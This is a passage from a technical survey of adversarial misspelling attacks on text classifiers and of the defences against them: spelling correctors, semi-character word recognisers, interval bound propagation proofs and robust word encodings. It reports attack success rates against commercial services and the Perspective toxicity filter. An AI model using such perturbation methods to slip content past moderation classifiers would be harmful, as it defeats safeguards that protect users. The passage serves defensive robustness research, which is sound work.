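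| Service | Texts | Attack success rate | With spell-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AWS | Film reviews | 100% | 20.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | Film reviews | 100% | 32.2% |
| Google Cloud NLP | Film reviews | 70.1% | 22.2% |
| Perspective | Wikipedia comments | 60.1% | 35.6% |

The spell-checker stopped most of the attacks but corrected fewer than 10% of the word substitutions, and Li and colleagues noted that an attacker could use more of these. Some character edits also survived correction. Gao and colleagues found that autocorrection raised a word-level network's accuracy on AG's News from 12.3% to 82.1% when DeepWordBug had inserted one letter per word, but only from 14.3% to 33.7% when it had deleted two.

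### What researchers believed afterwards

These attacks showed that reading characters is not enough to make a model robust. DeepWordBug did less harm to the character-level network than to the word-level one, but it did not search for the most harmful letter. HotFlip did, and it had a success rate of 98.2% against its character-level target using only replacements.

Training on attacked texts seemed more promising, although the results depended on how researchers tested it. When Ebrahimi and colleagues ran a new HotFlip attack on their retrained network, it still succeeded 69.3% of the time. Training on random replacements had lowered the rate only to 95.6%. Li and colleagues reported a much larger improvement on IMDB reviews, where retraining a recurrent network cut TextBugger's success rate from 86.7% to 11.6%. But they appear to have tested the retrained network on texts designed to fool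 the original one, so a new attack might have succeeded more often.

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that large models could now cope with typos, which translation systems had for years been believed unable to do. They swapped two adjacent letters in a growing share of the words and estimated how much quality would fall if every word had a swap. They measured quality with COMET, an automatic score on which all their systems got between 88 and 90 points for translating clean German into English. A small system that handled only this language pair lost 66 points. NLLB, a model for 202 languages, lost 18, and GPT-3.5 lost 4. The typos were random, and so less harmful than typos chosen to cause errors, but they were as dense as the swaps that had made the systems of 2017 fail.

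NLLB was not specially trained for robustness, and its size and range of languages do not fully explain the improvement. In a similar English-to-French test, a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB was robust, while M2M, another multilingual model of about the same size, did almost as badly as the small system.

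## Recognising the intended words before classifying, 2017 to 2019

Spell-checkers had stopped most of TextBugger's attacks, while retraining classifiers on attacked texts had given uneven results. A natural next step was to build a better corrector and run every text through it before classification. Sperduti and Moreo call such systems double-step methods and note that many industrial applications already work this way. One corrector can serve many classifiers, and training it requires no hand-labelled data, because a program can misspell ordinary sentences and use the originals as the correct answers.

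A misspelling may fit several words. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, give the example of "stupd", which is one edit away from both "stupid" and "stud". Their corrector lists the dictionary words closest in spelling to the error and picks the one whose numerical representation best matches those of the surrounding words, giving the most weight to the words nearest the error. In tests on online comments where a program had misspelled the most toxic word, it restored the right word 84.0% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the best of three existing spell-checkers.

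### A network that ignores the order of inner letters

The scrambled "Cmabrigde" paragraph inspired the design of an earlier recogniser. In *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) give their network each word as three lists of numbers. The first list marks the word's first character, the second counts how often each character occurs inside the word, regardless of order, and the third marks the last character. "University", for example, becomes a "U" at the start, two i's and one each of e, n, r, s, t and v in the middle, and a "y" at the end.

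The table shows what the network receives for "beautiful" and four misspellings of it.

| Spelling | First letter | Inner letters | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| beuatiful (swap) | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| beatiful (deletion) | b | a, e, f, i, t, u | l |
| beautixful (insertion) | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u, x | l |
| beautidul (replacement) | b | a, d, e, i, t, u, u | l |

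The swap has no effect, because "beautiful", "beuatiful" and the other 2,518 orderings of the inner letters all give the network the same input. The insertion and the deletion each change one count by one, and the replacement changes two counts. These misspellings give inputs close to the original's, but the network has to learn which word they stand for.

Different words can also look identical in this format, such as "form" and "from" or "there" and "three". The network uses the sentence to choose between them. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads the words in order and learns what to remember from earlier ones. At each position, it assigns a probability to every word in a 10,000-word vocabulary and outputs the most likely one.

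Context does not always show which words were intended. Matt Davis's page at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit includes a sentence that a reader devised to be as ambiguous as possible: "The sprehas had ponits and patles". It could be about sherpas with pitons and plates, shapers with points and pleats, or seraphs with pintos and petals.

Such cases are rare in ordinary text. Sakaguchi and colleagues compared their network with Enchant, a widely used spell-checker, and with a convolutional network of the same kind as the charCNN that Belinkov and Bisk tested. They misspelled every word of more than three letters in 2,416 test sentences, leaving the first and last letters unchanged, and measured how many words each program restored.

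| Program | Inner letters scrambled | One letter deleted | One letter inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 17.2% | 21.3% | 35.0% |
| Enchant | 57.2% | 37.0% | 88.5% |
| Semi-character network | 99.0% | 85.7% | 96.7% |

Enchant's version of the "Cmabrigde" paragraph began "Ecuadoran to a searcher at Brigade Nerviness". The semi-character network made one mistake, correcting "rscheearch" to "research" instead of "researcher". The misspelling ends in "h", and the network relies on last letters.

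Deletions were the hardest for it because they remove information. "Mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss", and "place" without its "l" is "pace". Insertions leave all the original letters in the word.

Sakaguchi and colleagues also trained versions of the network that ignored the order of more letters. Accuracy on scrambled words was 98.7% when the last letter was mixed in with the inner ones, 98.1% when the first letter was, and 96.8% when both were. The first letter helped the network more than the last, which matches the order of difficulty that Rayner and colleagues found in human readers. The differences are small, though, and the standard version received more numbers as input.

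### Putting the recogniser before the classifier

Pruthi and colleagues used this network as a defence by putting a word recogniser W in front of a classifier C, so that the prediction for a text x is C(W(x)). W was a semi-character network that read each sentence in both directions, so it could use later words as well as earlier ones to recognise each word. They made a random edit to each word of the SST film reviews, using all four kinds of edit, and trained W to output the original words. They trained C separately.

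In an example from the code repository for *Combating Adversarial Misspellings* (2019), the word recogniser W turns "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" into "nicest acting i have ever witnessed". The repair is easier than it looks because, in the semi-character format, "nicset" and "atcing" are identical to the correct words and "witsesed" lacks only an "n".

Words outside W's vocabulary were a bigger problem. Pruthi and colleagues objected that the earlier tests had counted only words in the network's vocabulary. By that standard, a recogniser that handled only a handful of words could still score 100%. An attacker can look for words outside the vocabulary. W's was limited to 10,000 words, while the reviews contained more than 16,000. In the test reviews, 5.25% of the words never appeared in the training reviews.

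When W meets such a word, it usually outputs UNK, and the system needs a fallback. Suppose a review praises an "incandescent" performance, W does not know the word, and an attacker has changed it to "incandecsent". Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks:

- **Pass-through:** The classifier receives the string as it stands, "incandecsent".
- **Neutral word:** The classifier receives "a", a word about equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews.
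- **Background model:** A second recogniser makes a guess. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on 54,000 IMDB film reviews, with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, so it may well know "incandescent".

Used alone, the background model got 8.7% of the words in misspelled test reviews wrong, compared with 6.9% for the two models together when it only filled in for W. It did worse alone because it had many more words to choose from and had learned their frequencies from a different set of reviews.

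### Accuracy under attack

The attack followed the reading-based rules described earlier and edited only the inside of longer words. It tried every allowed single edit, so the accuracy for one edit is the true robust accuracy for the reviews tested. It chose the second edit by greedy search, so the accuracy for two edits is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For a review with 1,500 allowed single edits, the greedy search takes about 3,000 trials, whereas trying all pairs would take about a million.

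The two edits never fall in the same word, so each attacked word contains a single edit, of a kind that W was trained on. TextAttack, a software library that includes a version of this attack, also allows only one edit per word.

Pruthi and colleagues compared the recogniser with two kinds of retraining. In data augmentation, they added an equal number of reviews with one random edit to BERT's training set. In adversarial training, they added misspelled reviews that fooled the current classifier, retrained it, and repeated this with new ones until the classifier stopped improving. They also tested After the Deadline, the best free spell-checker they could find. The table gives BERT's accuracy on SST when the attacker could use any of the four kinds of edit.

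| Defence | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Data augmentation | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spell-checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background model | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

With the neutral word, the recogniser recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy under both one-edit and two-edit attacks. The attacks were fair, since 48 of the 50 attacked reviews in the human check kept their sentiment.

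Retraining barely helped against one edit and made BERT worse against two. The retrained models made few errors on their training data but failed on misspellings of new words. A classifier that learns that a review containing "beuatiful" is favourable has learned little about "delihgtful". The classifier also gets only one label per review, while the recogniser gets the right answer for every word.

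The recogniser's protection varied with the kind of edit. With the neutral word, accuracy under one edit was 88.3% for swaps, 81.1% for deletions, 78.8% for neighbouring-key replacements and 78.0% for insertions. Accuracy under swaps equals accuracy on unaltered text because an inner swap does not change W's input, so it cannot change the classifier's prediction, however many words the attacker alters. The spell-checker did slightly better than the recogniser on neighbouring-key replacements, with 80.0%, but worse on the other three kinds of edit.

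Accuracy is 75.0% when the attacker may use any of the four kinds of edit, which is lower than the accuracy against any one kind alone, because the attacker needs only one edit that works.

### The cost on correctly spelled text

Using the neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy by two points on unaltered film reviews. It lowered accuracy more in a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same. Pruthi and colleagues tested this on 200 sentence pairs from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, with a recogniser they had retrained on that corpus.

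| Defence | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 60.0% | 31.0% |
| Spell-checker | 89.9% | 75.8% | 61.6% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.0% | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 84.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The neutral word lost five points on unaltered text because the recogniser changed correctly spelled names it did not know. Names often decide whether two sentences describe the same event, but they are rarely needed to tell whether a film review is favourable. Pass-through left unknown names alone and lost no points on unaltered text. It was also slightly better against one edit and only one point worse against two. The best fallback therefore depends on the task and on how often attacks are likely.

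Jones and colleagues later found a larger loss of accuracy on unaltered text. When they put a recogniser with the neutral word in front of BERT, average accuracy across six language tasks fell from 86.2% to 78.2%. The largest drop, from 71.1% to 54.9%, was on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

Some spellings have no single correct form to restore. Sperduti and Moreo give the example of "labor" and "labour", and point out that normalising a text can erase dialect that a later step needs. A misspelling can also carry meaning, as when a writer types "woooow" for emphasis, which a sentiment classifier could use.

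### Why word-level models lost less

Pruthi and colleagues ran the same attack on three other classifiers, all LSTMs. One took whole words as input, one took characters, and one took both. The table shows their accuracy without any defence. The last column gives the attack success rate for one edit, which adjusts for differences in their accuracy on unaltered text.

| Input format | No edits | One edit | Two edits | Success rate, one edit |
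|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 30% |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 49% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 54% |

BERT was the most accurate of the four models on unaltered text, but after one edit it was less accurate than the word-level model. The word-level model is protected because it reads unknown words as UNK, which hides the differences between misspellings. In a review with 12 editable words, an attacker can do little more than choose which word to erase. Erasing one word is sometimes enough to change the classification, since a review may depend on a single word such as "beautiful".

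The results for each kind of edit support this explanation. The word-level model's accuracy varied little across the four kinds, from 60.0% with insertions to 64.3% with swaps. The character-level model's accuracy varied more, from 33.8% with insertions, which can produce the most misspellings, to 53.6% with swaps, which can produce few. If the damage came only from losing the original word, the kind of edit should affect the character-level model about as little as the word-level model.

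BERT was still more accurate than the word-level model when both used the recogniser and the neutral word, scoring 75.0% against one edit compared with 63.2%. The recogniser gives BERT much of the word-level model's advantage, because BERT then receives only words from W's vocabulary.

### Counting what reaches the classifier

Pruthi and colleagues measured this advantage as sensitivity. For a recogniser W and a sentence s, let s′₁, …, s′ₙ be all the versions that a given kind of edit can produce by misspelling one randomly chosen word. Let V be the step that converts text into the classifier's input format, such as word numbers or a sequence of characters. Then

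sensitivity = average over s of u(V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ))) / n,

where u counts the distinct inputs.

Suppose, for example, that W recognises five of the seven misspellings of "beautiful" that lack one inner letter, but outputs UNK for "beutiful" and "beautiul".

- With the neutral word, the classifier receives either "beautiful" or "a". Sensitivity is 2/7, or 29%.
- With pass-through, a character-level classifier receives "beautiful", "beutiful" or "beautiul", so sensitivity is 3/7, or 43%. A word-level classifier turns both misspellings into UNK and stays at 2/7.
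- With the background model, suppose the guesses are "bountiful" and "bashful". Both are real words, so sensitivity is 3/7 even for a word-level classifier.

The measured values follow the same pattern. The next table compares them with each system's word error, the share of words it got wrong in reviews where every eligible word was misspelled. The accuracy figures are for one and two edits of any kind.

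| Fallback | Word error | Sensitivity, word-level | Accuracy, word-level | Sensitivity, BERT | Accuracy, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background model | 6.9% | 13.1% | 59.6% / 49.0% | 14.7% | 73.0% / 67.5% |
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 11.3% | 63.2% / 52.4% | 30.3% | 68.0% / 58.5% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 63.2% / 54.0% | 11.3% | 75.0% / 68.0% |

The background model had the lowest word error by a wide margin and the neutral word had the highest, yet the neutral word gave better accuracy under attack. When the background model is wrong, it gives the classifier a real word with its own meaning, and the attacker can search for the misspelling that produces the most misleading word. The neutral word is wrong more often, but each error gives the classifier the same harmless word.

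The margin for BERT is small. The defended versions' accuracies are all whole or half percentages, which suggests a sample of 200 reviews, the size of the small test option in the published code. A two-point lead would then be four reviews. But the neutral word also beat the background model with all three LSTM classifiers, against both one and two edits, so the result is probably not due to chance.

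Pruthi and colleagues concluded that sensitivity mattered more than word error among these systems, whose error rates were all fairly low. The results for pass-through and the neutral word fit this conclusion well. The two have the same sensitivity and nearly the same accuracy with the word-level classifier, but with BERT, pass-through has almost three times the sensitivity and is 7 to 10 points less accurate.

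In one of their results, for the classifier that reads both words and characters, the background model was a worse defence than pass-through even though it had a lower word error and half the sensitivity. It scored 59.4% against 61.5% for one edit and 49.8% against 56.5% for two. Sensitivity measures how many different inputs an attacker can produce but not how harmful they are, and a plausible wrong word may do more damage than several meaningless strings.

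Sensitivity is also misleading for comparing kinds of edit. With the neutral word, it was 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for insertions, although insertions did far more harm. A nine-letter word such as "beautiful" has only six inner swaps, so even a perfect recogniser, which always returns the same word, has a sensitivity of 1/6, or 17%. The same word has 201 possible insertions, so a sensitivity of 0.8% means one or two distinct inputs to the classifier. With pass-through and a classifier that reads characters or subwords, sensitivity to insertions was 19.2%, which would be about 39 distinct inputs for this word.

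### Stronger correctors

A stronger corrector may not help much if recognition and defence are partly separate problems. Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020) tested this in *NeuSpell* by combining the semi-character network with ELMo, a pre-trained language model that represents each word according to its context. On essays and other texts, mostly by learners of English, the semi-character network alone corrected 76.7% of the spelling mistakes, and the combination corrected 79.8%.

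They then repeated the attack on SST with both correctors, using pass-through as the fallback. The table shows accuracy against one and two edits of any kind.

| Classifier's input | Semi-character network | With ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 63.2% / 52.4% | 64.0% / 58.0% |
| Characters | 51.6% / 39.8% | 51.5% / 41.0% |
| Words and characters | 61.5% / 56.5% | 64.0% / 54.5% |

ELMo brought a large gain only for the word-level classifier under two edits. For the character-level classifier under two edits, replacing pass-through with the neutral word had raised accuracy from 39.8% to 48.4%, much more than ELMo did, and required no new model.

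Training data made more difference to ordinary spelling correction than ELMo did. The semi-character network corrected 64.2% of the mistakes in the same texts after training on random edits, and 76.0% after training on misspellings modelled on real ones. Karpukhin and colleagues had likewise found that synthetic noise helped translation systems only if it contained the right kinds of edit.

In *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained one network to flag words that an attacker had probably altered and a second to estimate the original word's numerical representation from the context. The system then replaced the flagged word with one that had a similar representation. Because this method looks for words that do not fit, it can also catch word substitutions, which a spelling corrector would leave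 alone.

### Edits outside the training set

The recogniser's good results came from attacks that closely matched its training. *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) tested it on a wider set of changes, including missing spaces ("Aman isdriving a car"), missing vowels ("A mn is drvng a cr"), phonetic spellings and lookalike characters. It restored these sentences poorly. Missing spaces are a particular problem because the recogniser outputs one word per input string, so it cannot split "isdriving" into two words.

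Keller and colleagues did not train their system on any particular attack. It first generates different ways to divide each string into words and word-pieces, and gives each candidate a probability based on its Levenshtein distance from the string. It then hides one position at a time, uses BERT to predict which words would fit there, and multiplies the two sets of probabilities. Each pass improves the context for the next. The system then uses the language model GPT to help choose between the remaining versions of the sentence. It restored sentences about as well as crowd workers who had seen three examples, and sometimes better. But Keller and colleagues measured only how well it restored text, and the experiments with the background model had shown that better restoration does not guarantee a better defence.

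The recogniser was also weak against the four kinds of edit it was designed to handle once the attacker had more freedom. When Jones and colleagues allowed a typo in every word, BERT averaged only 35.3% accuracy with the recogniser using the neutral word as its fallback. Abad Rocamora and colleagues raised their attack's success rate against the recogniser from 70.3% to 100% by dropping the rules about which letters and words an attacker may edit.

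## Proving that keyboard slips cannot change a prediction, 2019

Stronger attacks showed that the word recogniser was less robust than it had first appeared. Huang and colleagues wanted a proof of robustness that no later attack could overturn. They asked whether one can prove, without trying every version of a text, that replacing up to three characters with neighbouring keys never changes a classifier's prediction.

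One example is the 26-letter review "you 've seen them a million times .", in which each letter has one possible replacement. A computer can check all 2,951 altered versions, but the longest reviews have more than a million.

The proof technique came from image recognition. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks to withstand small changes to every pixel of a picture. They also showed that a failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. A standard attack with 200 steps and ten restarts could not make a small network misclassify a picture of an eight, but an exhaustive search found an altered version that it classified as a two.

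Interval bound propagation starts with the lowest and highest values that each pixel can take. It uses these to calculate the same bounds for each number in the next layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

### Enclosing every version of a text

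Unlike a pixel, which can become slightly brighter, a letter can only be replaced by another letter. A character-level network represents each character by a list of numbers called an embedding, and a typo replaces one list with another. Giving every number a range that covers both the letter and its neighbour on the keyboard would let all the letters change at once. For the 26-letter review, these ranges would contain 2^26 versions, or about 67 million.

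Huang and colleagues built a tighter region in three steps:

1. They took the embeddings of the original text and of every version with one replacement, which gives 27 points for the example.
2. They formed the convex hull of these points, the smallest region that contains them and all their weighted averages.
3. They stretched the hull away from the original by the number of allowed edits, δ. If x is the original and p is a version with one replacement, the corner at p moves to x + δ(p − x).

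*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) gives a two-letter example. The text is "ab", and a slip can turn "a" into "z" or "b" into "g". If each embedding is a single number, 0 for the original letter and 1 for its neighbour, then "ab" is the point (0, 0), "zb" is (1, 0) and "ag" is (0, 1). The triangle between these points excludes "zg" at (1, 1), which is correct if the attacker can make only one edit. For two edits, two of the corners move to (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the triangle now includes "zg", which lies halfway between them.

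The same reasoning works for any text. A version with k replacements in different places, where k is at most δ, is x plus k steps of the form p − x. This is a weighted average of k stretched corners, each with weight 1/δ, and x, with weight 1 − k/δ, so the stretched hull contains it. The hull has the same number of corners however many edits the attacker may make, so a proof for six edits takes no more computation than a proof for one. The drawback is that the hull also contains points that match no text, such as (2, 0).

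### Passing bounds through the layers

In an invented example, a network reads "ab" as two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer calculates 1 + x₁ − x₂ and 2 + x₁, then applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, to give u and v. The last layer calculates the margin, u − v + 3, which is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score. The prediction is right if the margin is positive.

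| Input | x₁, x₂ | u | v | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| zb | 1, 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| ag | 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| zg | 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The network is right on all four texts. To prove this with intervals, we first evaluate both expressions at the corners of the stretched hull, where linear functions reach their lowest and highest values. At (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), the first expression equals 1, 3 and −1, and the second equals 2, 4 and 2. Their intervals are therefore [−1, 3] and [2, 4]. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so we only need to apply it to the endpoints, which gives [0, 3] for u and [2, 4] for v.

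The last layer uses only these intervals. The lowest margin combines the low end of u, which has a positive weight, with the high end of v, which has a negative weight, giving 0 − 4 + 3 = −1. The highest margin is 3 − 2 + 3 = 4. The proof fails because the lowest margin is below zero, even though the network is robust. With a constant of 5 instead of 3, the lowest margin would be 1 and the proof would succeed.

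The bound is too pessimistic because no single input produces both extremes. Inside the hull, v reaches 4 only at (2, 0), where u is 3. Separate intervals for u and v leave out this connection, so certified accuracy can fall well below robust accuracy.

Huang and colleagues say their method takes two passes through the network, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, point out that the first layers must also process every single-edit version of the input separately. Under Huang and colleagues' rules, there are still far fewer single-edit versions than an exhaustive check of three replacements can require.

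### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training produces networks whose intervals are usually too wide to prove anything, so Huang and colleagues made narrow intervals part of the training goal. Their loss was

L = κ ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ, y),

where y is the correct label, ℓ is the usual classification loss and z is the list of scores for the unaltered text. The list ẑ holds the worst-case scores, with the correct label at its lower bound and every other label at its upper bound. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0.25, so that the network first learns the task and then learns to make its predictions provable.

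With two labels, ℓ equals ln(1 + e^(−margin)). The invented network has a margin of 2 on "ab", which gives an ordinary loss of 0.13, and its lowest margin of −1 gives a worst-case loss of 1.31. At κ = 0.25, L is 0.25 × 0.13 + 0.75 × 1.31 = 1.02. The worst-case term makes up almost all of this total, so training would mostly adjust the weights to raise the lower bound.

### What exhaustive search revealed

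Huang and colleagues tested small networks with one convolutional layer on SST and compared interval training with three alternatives. The exhaustive figures in the table are exact robust accuracies for up to three changes. The attacker replaced letters in the texts given to character-level networks, and replaced words with synonyms in the texts given to word-level networks.

| Training | Characters: clean | HotFlip | Exhaustive | Words: clean | HotFlip | Exhaustive |
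|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Random changes | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Adversarial (HotFlip) | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Interval | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

In an exhaustive search for the worst possible typos, the character-level network was 73.1% accurate with interval training and 25.8% accurate with adversarial training. The typos lowered the interval-trained network's accuracy by only 1.1 points, or about 20 of the 1,821 test reviews. Testing with HotFlip alone would make adversarial training look like the best character-level defence, because it had higher accuracy than interval training both under that attack and on unaltered text.

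The interval-trained character network's clean accuracy was 5.6 points below that of normal training. Whether the added robustness justifies this loss depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker always finds a harmful version where one exists, the interval-trained character network gives more right answers than the adversarially trained one once about 9% of the reviews come from that attacker. For the word-level networks, the figure is about 63%. With the smaller synonym spaces, HotFlip missed fewer harmful versions, and interval training had less room to improve on adversarial training.

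A large perturbation space does not always produce a large gap between accuracy under HotFlip and accuracy under exhaustive search. Stories in AG's News had up to 260,282 versions with two character replacements, yet adversarial training scored 85.5% under HotFlip and 81.6% under exhaustive search. Two wrong letters probably do little to make a story's topic harder to recognise. Interval training scored 87.1% on both tests, but its clean accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 90.5% for adversarial training.

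Jones and colleagues later cited 74.9% as the robust accuracy of interval training on SST. The correct figure is 73.1%; 74.9% is adversarial training's score against HotFlip.

The 73.1% figure comes from checking every version, but the interval proofs certified a comparable share of the reviews. They also still certified many reviews at four to six replacements, where exhaustive search was impractical. The proofs mostly failed for networks without interval training, partly because a word and its synonym can have very different embeddings, which makes the hull large. When Huang and colleagues used word embeddings that place synonyms close together, they could certify up to 33.2% more reviews, even with normal training.

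Letters have no such natural similarity, but the character-level networks learned their own embeddings. Interval training may have moved the embeddings of letters on neighbouring keys so close together that the network hardly distinguished them. That would make the network robust to these slips but somewhat less accurate on correctly spelled text.

The proofs covered only one neighbouring key per letter, although most keys have several. A proof that covers "seen" mistyped as "sern" therefore does not necessarily cover "sewn".

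Jia and colleagues developed interval training for synonyms at the same time. Their attacker could replace every word at once, so a box around each word's possible embeddings was enough, without a stretched hull. They also worked out interval rules for multiplication and softmax, which extended the method from convolutional networks to LSTMs and to attention, the core operation in BERT. Their models kept 75% accuracy under attack on IMDB reviews and on SNLI, a dataset that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

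### Why depth and clean accuracy suffer

Huang and colleagues warned that their bounds would probably loosen in deeper networks. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. Suppose a network has two linear layers, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and each input can move by ε in either direction. The outputs can then move by up to |W₂W₁|ε, where the bars mean the absolute value of each entry. Interval bounds give |W₂||W₁|ε instead, which can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying the matrices prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling.

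The invented network shows the same problem. Changing "a" to "z" raises u and v equally, so the margin stays the same, but the interval calculation includes the rise in v without the matching rise in u, which lowers the margin it can prove. Each further layer adds more errors of this kind. Mao and colleagues proved that in linear networks with random starting weights, the true range as a fraction of the interval range shrinks exponentially with depth.

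Interval training narrows the gap by favouring weights whose effects do not cancel, which restricts what the network can calculate. If the bounds are exact in a two-layer linear network with d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix can vary freely, or 19 of 100 when d is ten. In experiments on images, interval training brought ReLU networks close to this condition and reduced their clean accuracy. The same restriction probably explains much of the 5.6 points lost on SST.

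### Typos that change the length

Intervals need a fixed number of inputs in fixed positions. Inserting or deleting a letter changes the length of the text and shifts everything after it, so Huang and colleagues' proofs cannot cover these edits.

Zhang and colleagues extended the stretched hull to swaps, which keep the length the same. Interval training on this larger region, with one swap and one neighbouring-key replacement allowed, reduced a character-level network's clean accuracy on SST to 58.8%, not far above guessing, and its robust accuracy was 47.0%. Searching for the worst swap during training and using intervals only for replacements raised clean accuracy to 70.2% and robust accuracy to 48.7%.

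This combination also works for insertions and deletions. It raised robust accuracy from 24.4% to 55.2% when the attacker could make one insertion and one replacement, and from 25.8% to 44.8% with one deletion and one replacement. Part of the training relies on search, so the combination gives no proof, and Zhang and colleagues had to measure these accuracies by trying every version.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the interval method to insertions and deletions by running the first layers on every text one edit away from the original. With all characters allowed, an SST review has up to 33,742 such texts. Stretching the hull also no longer covers a second edit. On average, the proof took longer than checking every one-edit version, so later certificates used other methods.

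With subword tokens, even replacing a single letter can change how many tokens the network receives and shift all the later ones. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that replacing a given share of characters at random changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping the same share of words.

Jones and colleagues list BERT's depth and its activation function as two more obstacles to using interval training with it. The activation function falls slightly before it rises, so its lowest value over an interval can lie between the endpoints. This obstacle seems easier to overcome than depth, since the function has a single known minimum that the bounds could take into account.

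Proofs for transformers such as BERT remain limited. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tightened the bounds for attention and tested them on small transformers and TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Their proofs cover small shifts in the embeddings of chosen words, not typos.

Even for small networks of other types, proofs still depend on special training. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested two-layer networks on IMDB reviews with synonym substitutions. For networks without interval training, the researchers could not certify any reviews, and their attacks left about 50% classified correctly, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to about 50%.

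## Giving words that share a typo the same code, 2020

Interval proofs weaken as a network gets deeper, and they require special training for each task. Jones and colleagues obtained guarantees for BERT by changing its input instead of the network. Their method, robust encodings, replaces each word with a code before the classifier receives the text. A word and its typos usually get the same code. Unlike UNK, which hides typos by erasing the word, a code keeps information about which word it was.

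A function α turns a text x into codes, and a classifier g takes those codes and outputs the prediction g(α(x)). Jones and colleagues fix α in advance and train g in the ordinary way on coded texts, so g can have any architecture. Their published software builds one set of codes and loads it for every task.

Because α codes each word separately, a program can list the possible codes for each word's typos and then combine them. Suppose the typos of "was" have two possible codes, while those of "the", "movie" and "miserable" have only one per word. The 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable" then reduce to two inputs. If the classifier labels both correctly, no allowed typo can make it wrong. Repeating this for every text in a test set gives the exact robust accuracy, not just a lower bound.

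### Stability and fidelity

Codes are stable if each word's typos map to only a few of them, and have high fidelity if a classifier using them still performs its task well. These aims conflict. If all words shared one code, no typo could change a prediction, but the classifier would be useless. Giving every string its own code would leave the classifier as vulnerable to typos as before.

Jones and colleagues take the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of American English as their vocabulary and sort them into groups. All words in a group share a code, the group's most frequent word, so that BERT can use what it learned about real words in pre-training. A string outside the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word that it could be a typo of. If there is no such word, the string is replaced with the symbol that BERT uses for a hidden word.

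Let ρ(w) be the frequency of a word w as a share of all text, B(w) the set of its allowed versions and π(w) its code. The codes that an attacker can reach from w are

B_π(w) = {π(w′) : w′ in B(w)}.

The stability of a grouping C is

Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(w) |B_π(w)|,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and the bars count the codes in the set. This is minus the average number of codes within an attacker's reach, so the best possible value is −1. Stability is similar to Pruthi and colleagues' sensitivity, but it gives frequent words more weight and does not divide by the number of perturbations.

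Fidelity is harder to define because different tasks need different information. The numbers 2 and 6 can share a code if the task is to tell odd from even, but not if it is to find the remainder after division by 3. Jones and colleagues therefore use word frequency as a general guide. If "at" and "abet" share a code, the classifier will mostly learn to handle "at", which is far more common, so most of the extra errors will be on the few texts that contain "abet".

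To express this as a formula, they represent each word by a list v_w that has a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. They represent each group by μ, the average of its words' lists, weighted by frequency. Fidelity is then

Fid(C) = −Σ ρ(w) ‖v_w − μ_c(w)‖²,

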